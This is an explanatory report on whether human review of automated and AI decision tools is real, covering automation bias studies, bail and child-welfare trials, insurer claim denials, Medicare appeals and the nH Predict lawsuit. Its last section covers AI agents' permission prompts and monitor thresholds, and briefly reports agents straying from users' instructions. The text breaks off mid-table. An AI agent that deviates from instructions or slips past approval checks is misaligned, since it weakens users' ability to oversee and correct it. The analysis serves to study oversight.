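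The immigration department replies that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Both points may be true, but an officer who reads a few cells of a spreadsheet instead of a bank statement and a letter still relies on someone else's view of what matters. The complaints don't show how often this happened or how many refusals it caused. Officers' standard templates could also make a refusal sound generic even after a careful reading.

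Chinook has an advantage over a language model because it only copies set fields into a spreadsheet. It can't add a phone call that never happened, and it leaves out much the same things for every applicant. A lawyer who learns what it omits can put the important facts where an officer will see them. A language model may include a threatening call in one summary and omit it from the next, so an applicant can't prepare for its omissions in the same way.

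### Consult

Omissions do less damage when a summary covers thousands of people and no individual's case depends on it. The UK government's Consult tool uses a language model to propose themes in the public's answers to official consultations and match the answers to those themes. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, the government team that built it, reported in 2025 on a trial in which officials checked the tool's work on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures.

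The team measured agreement with the officials by an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Consult scored about 0.76. If precision and recall were equal, for every 100 matches that the officials considered right, the tool would have found 76 and added 24 that they rejected. The team reported that these differences had little effect on which themes were most common.

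That may be good enough for a minister who wants to know what most people are worried about. But one response from a nurse who has spotted a dangerous gap in the rules can be worth more than 500 that repeat a slogan, and an overall score hardly changes if the tool misses her point. The score may also overstate how well the tool works, since officials who check a proposed list of themes may accept some that they wouldn't have come up with themselves.

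### Job interviews by AI

Software that mediates between applicants and decision-makers can also give decision-makers more evidence. In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed the interviews and made the hiring decisions in all three groups.

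With AI interviews, job offers rose by 12%, the number of people who started work rose by 18%, and the number still in the job after 30 days rose by 17%, although recruiters had predicted worse results. Applicants who had a choice picked the AI 78% of the time. Transcripts show that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, which may explain the better hiring results. Recruiters also gave more weight to a standardised test when the AI had done the interview, so the change affected how they judged applicants as well as what they knew about them.

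The experiment is good evidence that putting a machine between an applicant and an official does not always leave the official less well informed. But it tested who should ask the questions, not whether a recruiter can rely on a summary of the answers, so it does not show that summaries are safe. A similar asylum tool would help during the interview, for example by prompting the caseworker to ask the shopkeeper whether anyone had contacted him in the capital.

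## Recommendations and how often humans depart from them

An official who has the whole file and time to read it may still sign whatever outcome the software proposes. She may have checked the proposal and agreed with it, or not checked it. How often staff override a system therefore means little as evidence of human control unless someone also knows what the staff would have decided without the advice. Organisations still like to cite the figure as proof that humans are in control.

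### How a recommendation affects a decision

Following a recommendation can be perfectly sensible, because it may contain useful information. Suppose a benefits officer knows that about one claim in five has a serious error. A tool flags 80% of the claims that have one and 10% of the claims that don't. When it flags a claim, the chance of an error rises from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%.

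She ought to look at that claim differently. But the calculation holds only if the flag adds new information. If the tool based the flag on a bank statement she has already read and found suspicious, she is counting the same statement twice.

A number can also pull a judgement towards it even when it contains no information, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 chose about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 chose about eight. An officer who would have estimated an overpayment at £2,000 may likewise settle on £3,000 because the software suggested £4,000, even if she has little confidence in the software.

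In many systems the recommendation is also the default, already filled in on the form. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing requires working out an alternative and typing the reasons. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, people can then accept a proposal just because rejecting it would leave them worse off.

Finally, the recommendation stays on record. If the officer follows it and the result is bad, she can point to the software. If she overrides it and the result is bad, her name is next to the override. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, B the blame for following a wrong one, C the blame for overriding a right one, and e the effort of an override. She overrides only if

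pB > (1 − p)C + e, or p > (C + e)/(B + C).

With B = 1, C = 4 and e = 0.5, she departs from the recommendation only if she is more than 90% sure that it is wrong. If she is 80% sure, she still signs it. More training in spotting errors would not help her, because she has already spotted this one.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

In automation bias, by contrast, the officer doesn't notice the contrary evidence or gives it too little weight. Researchers usually split it into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong flag despite evidence against it.

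Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it otherwise. Suppose an official is prejudiced against one ethnic group and accepts 90% of the unfavourable recommendations about its members, but only 60% of those about everyone else. If the software makes equal numbers of unfavourable recommendations about the two groups, she accepts 75% overall. She is using the software to support her prejudice, but the overall rate makes her look healthily independent of it.

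Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm any more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

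The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this is because it took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. That is plausible, but officials may also behave differently from members of the public, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The lack of automation bias means only that people gave no more weight to a machine's advice than to a human expert's, and they could still have given both too much.

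There is some evidence from real courts that judges follow recommendations selectively. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier work, including Alex Albright's finding that judges given pretrial risk scores overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. It also describes a study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. An average override rate would not have shown this pattern.

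### What a 95% agreement rate can show

In the invented figures below, two officials each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong. One official reads every file. The other reads none, but she overrides every twentieth recommendation because her manager gets suspicious if she accepts them all.

| | Reads every file | Overrides every twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
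| Wrong recommendations overridden | 38 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 12 of 960 | 48 of 960 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 14 | 86 |
| Overrides if 20 more cases have deliberately wrong advice | 19 | 1 |

The software alone would have made 40 wrong decisions. The first official reduces that number to 14 and the second more than doubles it, although both agree with the software equally often. A different agreement rate would not have shown whether an official improved the decisions either, because careful staff using an excellent tool would be expected to agree with it almost all the time.

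The test in the bottom row can distinguish them with only 20 cases because the tester knows in advance which answers are wrong. Airport security services have long run a similar test by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An office using this test would have to stop the planted recommendations from taking effect, and officials who know about the test may check more carefully while it lasts.

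A second test, withholding the recommendation in some randomly chosen cases, measures how much the advice changes officials' decisions. If they reach the same decisions with and without it, the tool has little influence on them, however often they agree with it. This test alone can't show whether the official or the tool is right, and an official who doesn't read the case file when she has advice may start reading it when she has none.

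Agreement can also be high because staff have little choice. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied loan consultants at a German bank, seed sorters at a biotechnology company and recruiters at a consumer-goods firm. At all three, management had given decisions to an AI tool that the experts could not easily overrule, but the experts still had to present the results to clients. Those who learned what a client needed and explained the decision accordingly were more successful in getting it accepted, which strengthened their own authority. A borrower who gets a thoughtful explanation from a loan consultant could easily assume that the consultant made the decision.

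### Child-welfare workers with faulty scores

Organisations rarely give staff wrong advice deliberately in serious cases, but child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received some by accident. These workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records, that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal reaches 18, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

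The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores shown to workers were incorrect. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. After excluding cases in which workers had no discretion, they had 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived.

The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose corrected score qualified for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

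The workers didn't follow the displayed score blindly either. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, compared with about 30% of the others. Later results support their choices, since more than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

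Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of those given the label by mistake, so they were more likely to override a wrong label. What the caller said, which the score leaves out, may have justified some of the investigations in the mislabeled cases. Below the highest scores, workers' decisions showed no comparable correction for overestimates.

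This is about as good as field evidence gets, but the errors were not randomly assigned, and the corrected score is itself only an estimate of a family's risk. A worker who ignored the display would also match the corrected score better than the faulty one, because she had read the same records that the corrected score uses. The shift after August 2016 suggests that workers did use the tool, although they investigated the truly high-risk cases at about the same rate whatever score they saw. It is therefore hard to say how much of the increase from 58% to 71% came from the label.

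De-Arteaga and her co-authors offer some reasons why the workers did well. The workers could still open the records behind the score, they heard the call themselves, and they had done the job for years without a score. New staff who have only worked with the tool may not do as well. The tool also didn't explain its score. A list of the inputs might have exposed the error or persuaded workers that they didn't need to look at the original records.

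*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) summarises later research on the same tool. That research found that the tool on its own would have produced racially biased decisions, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. The hotline workers knew little about how the tool worked and made a collaborative game of guessing. If the agency had pushed them to agree with the tool more often, its decisions would have been less fair.

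### A judge with and without the recommendation

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment calculates risk scores from age and nine facts about criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In a trial reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the assessment. They calculated it for all 1,891 cases, so they knew what the judge would have seen when it was withheld.

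The percentages below follow from the counts in the 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

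The judge's decisions matched the tool's advice about three times out of four when the judge saw it (right-hand column), and 70% of the time when the judge did not. Seeing the advice raised agreement by a net 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10. More decisions may have changed than that, if some moved away from the advice. As in Allegheny County, the overall rate hardly changed, but the judge required bail somewhat more often from people the tool rated as risky.

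The researchers also wanted to know whether the decisions got better, but nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment gets around this selective-labels problem. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people arrested would behave well if released, a number the researchers can't see. If the judge releases 60 of them without the tool and 62 with it, unnecessary bail falls from 20 to 18. The researchers see only the 60 and the 62, but the difference is 2 whether the hidden number is 80 or 90, provided that it is the same in both groups. With ℓ as the cost of one unnecessary bail relative to one release that goes wrong,

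change in harm = change in bad releases − ℓ × change in good releases.

The judge's error rate was not significantly different with the recommendation than without it. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse, though it must date from 2024 or earlier, since the 2024 version of the paper already included it.

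These are interim results, and The Good Men Project reports that a single judge held all the hearings over 30 months. In the trial, whether a decision was correct depends only on whether the person would have missed court or been arrested again. The main finding still agrees with other research. In *Man and machine*, a review of AI in criminal courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that decision aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

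### When people do follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even in the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

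Errors in advice from language models seem to do similar damage. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The group whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for the group with sound advice. Since the other three cases had no errors, the loss on the flawed ones was probably about twice the average. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small and involved no patients, but it tested doctors who had the kind of training many organisations try first as a remedy.

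A number between 1 and 20 comes without reasons, whereas a language model usually gives fluent reasons for its answer, even when the answer is wrong. Those reasons could help a doctor spot the mistake or make it more convincing. The trial did not compare answers with and without reasons, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring experiment with 528 people that used simulated recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. Participants who received no advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the advice favoured a group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The bias here came from the advice, whereas in the second Dutch experiment participants were selective about which advice to accept. Most recruiters have more experience and more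 at stake than people in an online study, but the hiring manager who only glances at the red files may well pay less attention than those participants did.

The judge and the radiologists may have differed because of the kind of task they faced. De-Arteaga and her co-authors point out that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis and from monitoring machines, where a right answer exists and the system might plausibly be better at finding it. The opposite tendency, distrust of algorithms after seeing them fail, appears mostly when the task is to predict human behaviour. The judge and the hotline workers were also experienced, had their own sources of information and could take time over a case. A caseworker with a large backlog might not do as well.

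### PxDx

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica with The Capitol Forum in March 2023, describes PxDx, a system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. The system compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. When they don't match, it puts the claim on a list for denial, and a company doctor signs the list. Over two months in 2022, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that the doctors could submit 50 denials at a time and never opened a patient's file.

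Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx only checks the codes for common, low-cost procedures against published coverage rules, and that this speeds up payment to doctors. It adds that the review happens after treatment, so no patient is denied care, and that doctors can correct a wrong code or appeal.

Some of this is reasonable, because if the rule is right and the codes are accurate, a doctor who reads the file will reach the same answer more slowly. But the reply is mostly a defence of the rule, with little about the doctor's part. Signing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A doctor who signs in batches can't notice that a treatment made sense for a reason missing from the codes, and the patient may then have to pay for it. Cigna could have let the software issue the denials openly,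 but putting a doctor's name on them makes them look like medical judgements.

### Lavender

A year later, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a graver use of recommendations in *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the army had used the Lavender system to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the list had as many as 37,000 names. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it for bombing, and that he added nothing as a human except a "stamp of approval". The check mainly confirmed that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women.

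Officers said that the army gave this approval after staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. Staff can use such a sample to estimate how many names on the full list are wrong, but not to identify them. An officer who checks only whether the target is male will notice if the system has wrongly picked a woman, but not if it has picked a civilian man who has a militant's old phone or a name similar to a militant's.

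The Israeli army denies this account. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the criteria in international law and the army's directives.

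The two accounts conflict on what an analyst did between receiving a name and approving a strike, which is the point that matters most. The officers are anonymous, and the army has not published records that would let outsiders check its version. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't contradict anything the officers describe, because it doesn't show how long people spend on the examination. Time logs and the number of names that analysts rejected, with their reasons, would be better evidence. If analysts rejected almost none of the names while believing that one in ten was wrong, the examination can't have been effective.

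### Judgement before advice

One way to protect human judgement is to have people record their own answer before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with other ways of making people stop and think, such as a delay before the advice appears. In their experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. Participants liked them less, and the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard.

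Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They apparently anchored on their first answer. The method therefore gives the human more effective authority, which improves decisions only where her judgement is better than the tool's. It did not make the radiologists slower.

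Recording a provisional answer before showing the recommendation is more clearly useful as a measurement. Suppose an official's provisional answers match the software's in 900 of 1,000 cases, and her final decisions match in 950. She changed her mind in 50 of the 100 cases where she first disagreed and kept her own answer in the other 50. The office knows exactly which decisions the advice altered and can have someone review those 50 instead of all 1,000. If she had changed her mind in 95 of the 100, the office would have reason to worry even if most of the changes were improvements.

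Asking people to record a provisional judgement before they see the advice fails if they learn to type in anything to get to it, so the method probably works best on a random share of cases. It also can't help when the organisation won't pay for people to read the cases. A Cigna doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim, for example, doesn't have time to form a provisional judgement.

### Protecting people who override

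A careful first judgement also doesn't help if the official is afraid to stand by it, and she has some reason to be. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit over a missed brain bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when the AI had flagged it, although the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. Telling participants how often the AI raises false alarms made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

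Protection would lower C, the blame for a mistaken override. In the earlier example, reducing C from 4 to 1 means that the officer overrides when she is 75% rather than 90% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If the organisation also removes the extra paperwork, the threshold falls to 50%. It could lower C by judging an override on what the officer knew at the time, and remove the extra paperwork by requiring reasons for a sample of agreements as well as overrides.

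This would also protect bad overrides, including the selective ones that Albright found. Older laboratory work suggests that people make fewer automation errors when they know they must account for their accuracy, so removing all accountability would probably increase those errors. An organisation can protect individual overrides and still check the overall pattern, for example by comparing how often an official overrides recommendations for different ethnic groups.

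There is little direct evidence for this remedy. Bernstein and colleagues show that mock jurors do assign the blame, but not that officials would decide better without it. Allegheny's workers overrode about a third of the mandatory labels even though each override needed a supervisor's approval, so an approval requirement doesn't completely stop experienced staff from overriding. Nobody seems to have run the obvious trial, which would drop the requirement for a random half of such cases and compare how many wrong and right labels workers overrule in each half.

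## Human review on request through appeals and escalation

In human review on request, a person reviews a case when someone affected by the decision appeals it or when the software escalates it. This spares staff the cases nobody disputes, which may be most of them, but a wrong refusal that nobody contests stays in force.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The largest official record of such requests comes from Medicare, the US federal health-insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. For many expensive services, the insurers require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve the service before they will pay for it. Software takes part in only some of these decisions, and the published figures don't separate those from the rest.

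*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, uses data that insurers must send to the government. In 2024 the insurers refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones they reconsidered. That comes to roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while the other 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

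The pattern is more extreme for patients who need a short stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests for admission, though one refused 0.4% and another 23%. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals. UnitedHealth, the largest of the insurers, reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's).

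### Why a reversal rate does not measure error

The 95% does not measure the share of all refusals that were wrong. Suppose that software refuses 10,000 claims, 100 people appeal, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes reverses 80 of those refusals. Then 80 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 20 were right, but nobody has reviewed the other 9,900. The error rate across all refusals could be anywhere from 0.8% (80 in 10,000), if the unreviewed refusals were all right, to 99.8% (9,980 in 10,000), if they were all wrong.

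In general, if people appeal a share *a* of refusals and the reviewer reverses a share *r* of the appeals, the error rate lies between

ar and 1 − a(1 − r).

The two differ by 1 − a, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. The reversal rate moves the range up or down but doesn't change its width. The table applies the formula to the 2024 figures. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) provides the figures for two costlier kinds of care, which it takes from a companion report by the inspector general.

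| | Refusals appealed | Appeals reversed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The reversal rates in the last three rows range from 36% to 95%, but the lowest possible error rates are all between 13% and 17%. Someone who ranked the three services by reversal rate could not tell whether ranking them by error rate would give the same order.

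Even these ranges are too generous, because they assume that the reviewer is always right. An appeal may succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the original refusal was reasonable given the file at the time. The insurer may also reverse a refusal to protect its rating or save money. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there hurts the plan's star rating, a public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to grant them all.

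KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) provides some support for this. In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the plans people buy on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of the other two programmes has an automatic independent review. The three programmes also cover different patients and treatments, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the outside reviewer. Insurers also don't have to publish the number of appeals behind these percentages, and one that reports no reversals may have had no appeals.

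A random sample avoids most of these problems. In 2022 HHS OIG reported on 250 prior-authorisation refusals drawn at random from one week in June 2019. Its reviewers found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than eight in ten of the refusals that people appealed. Both figures can be right, since the second covers only refusals that somebody thought worth appealing.

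The 13% rate partly favors the insurers, because it means most refusals followed the rules. It covers all services together, so the rate for nursing facilities could be much higher. If the 13% rate still held in 2024, about 530,000 of that year's 4.1 million refusals would have been wrong.

It is harder to explain why so few people appeal when they would probably win. Medicare's average payment for a nursing-facility stay was $16,000 in 2023, so a 95% chance of getting one was worth about $15,000, yet four in five refusals went unappealed. Some patients presumably didn't know their chances or were too ill to appeal, and others may have gone home and managed well enough. Only the last group didn't need a review, and the official data can't separate it from the others. If an insurer reverses nearly every refusal that people contest, whether a refused patient gets coverage depends mainly on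 whether they or someone close to them contests the refusal.

Winning an appeal doesn't change whatever produced the refusal. Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), a patients' group, repeats an account from the board chair of a nursing-home trade association, who said he had helped residents of his own chain appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". He has a commercial interest in longer stays, and the account doesn't include the number of residents affected. But it is plausible, because each successful appeal concerns one notice and the insurer can send another a few days later. To learn from appeals, an insurer would have to use the results to revise the rule or the software, and check whether similar patients who hadn't appealed deserved the same answer.

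### The nH Predict lawsuit

Reversal rates are central to the best-known lawsuit about software in Medicare Advantage. The suit concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with a database of about six million others to predict how many days of care she will need. It comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that the company renamed in 2024. HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter critical of insurers, tells the lead plaintiff's story in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023.

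The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth breached its insurance contracts by using nH Predict to deny care. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

Social media posts about the case often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The newsletter traces this to the complaint, which says that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere between 0.2% and 99.98%. The 0.2% figure is also only an allegation, and it is far below the appeal rates in the official data, perhaps because it measures something different.

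The HHS inspector general's figures for naviHealth are better evidence, but they concern whether a patient may enter a nursing facility, while nH Predict estimates how long she should stay. The company handled half of all requests for nursing-facility admission and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers decided themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. The inspector general doesn't report what part any software played in these decisions, and naviHealth may have received harder cases.

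More seriously, the newsletter alleges, citing internal documents, that in 2023 naviHealth set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the prediction, whoever signed the decision. If it applied to an average over many patients, they could have extended one stay and shortened another. An appeal matters more in the first case, because the patient is unlikely to have had a considered decision before it.

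In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the contract claims against UnitedHealth to continue. They rest on plan documents that, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, promise that clinical staff and physicians will decide on coverage. UnitedHealth then asked the court to start with the single question of whether the company had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" to refuse the named plaintiffs' care (quoted in US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2025). The court declined to split the case. The question would have left out cases in which doctors signed every refusal but followed the prediction each time.

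Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over more documents, granting six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request at least in part. The documents include information about how the company built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. In May the court reset the deadlines for evidence and for class certification, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members.

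The latest dispute is over damages. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has accepted (UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026)). *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that the company could have raised this defence months earlier. One of the plaintiffs' measures of damages is the extra premium that members paid for insurance they say they didn't get. By that measure, even members who never had a claim refused could have lost money, so the damages would not depend on who appealed. By October 2026 no court had certified the class or decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement.

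### The right to reach a person

Some laws give people a right to deal with a human before any dispute reaches a court. The GDPR does so for certain automated decisions. A broader Spanish customer-service law, passed in December 2025, lets customers of large companies and of basic services such as energy ask to speak to a person instead of a machine. It also sets a standard of about three minutes for answering most calls and gives companies a year to adapt.

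A waiting-time standard matters because a company can formally grant a right and still make it tiresome to use. In a comment under the newsletter's article, one reader complained that FedEx's automated telephone system hung up when asked for a person and put the caller through only after about ten attempts. This is a single unverified account, but hanging up on callers would reduce requests, as a difficult appeal form does.

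A customer who reaches an employee also needs that employee to be able to change the decision. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes human intervention as mediation by someone with the competence and authority to change the software's output. A call-centre worker who can see the refusal on her screen but cannot change it is unable to intervene in this sense. If she can change it but has only three minutes per call, the caller is not much better off.

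Yurrita and colleagues studied how people regard decisions that involve a human. They used a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, to help staff decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate. First they interviewed 21 people who let out their own homes to visitors. Thirteen found AI's ability to process data useful, mostly for a first screening, but many wanted a civil servant to correct its errors or listen to an explanation. One said that owners might lie, but that a person would at least give them a chance to argue.

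The researchers then showed 223 people a scenario in which a city used either software alone or software with a human. Participants considered the combination more able and better disposed towards them, and they also seem to have thought it had more integrity. Those who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker thought the process fairer. Whether the software used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public, made no clear difference to how much integrity they saw in it.

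Earlier results were mixed. Two studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between fully automated decisions and ones that a human supervised. In one of them, the human saw only the outputs the software was unsure about. The 2025 experiment also did not test an appeal, because the human was part of the original decision.

A public body could easily misread the study, because participants judged a description and nobody checked whether the human in the scenario made better decisions. A city might therefore win people's confidence by mentioning a civil servant who in practice changes nothing. People who believe that a competent person has already considered their case may also be less likely to ask for a review. The study didn't measure this, but a city could, by telling a random half of applicants how often its staff change the software's decisions and comparing the number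 of review requests from each half.

### When an AI agent asks for permission

Software can also request human review. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a company's files, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes approval checkpoints that the software around the model may include. At a checkpoint, the agent stops and asks its user before taking a step such as deleting a file.

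The user formally decides on each action the agent asks about. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these permission prompts. As with the officials who agreed with their software 95% of the time, the figure doesn't show whether people read what they approved. A more useful figure would be how often they approved the few actions they would have refused after a proper look.

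Unlike staff in an appeals office, the person who answers prompts is usually trying to get something else done, and the prompts take time from that work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents. One user, in the researchers' paraphrase, checked most of what the agent did because it strayed from instructions so often, and found that the work took several times longer than doing it alone. A user in that position has good reason to stop checking, or to turn the prompts off.

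Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which the user would refuse if she understood them, and that she can give proper attention to 100 prompts a day. She approves the rest without reading them. A monitoring program scores each action for risk and prompts her when the score reaches a threshold. The number of bad actions she stops is

H × R × min(1, c/n),

where H is the number of bad actions, R the share of them that trigger a prompt, c the number of prompts she can read and n the number she receives. With invented figures for the monitor, four settings compare as follows.

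| Setting | Prompts | Bad actions among them | Prompts she reads | Bad actions she stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Low threshold | 150 | 9 | 100 | 6 |
| Medium threshold | 100 | 8 | 100 | 8 |
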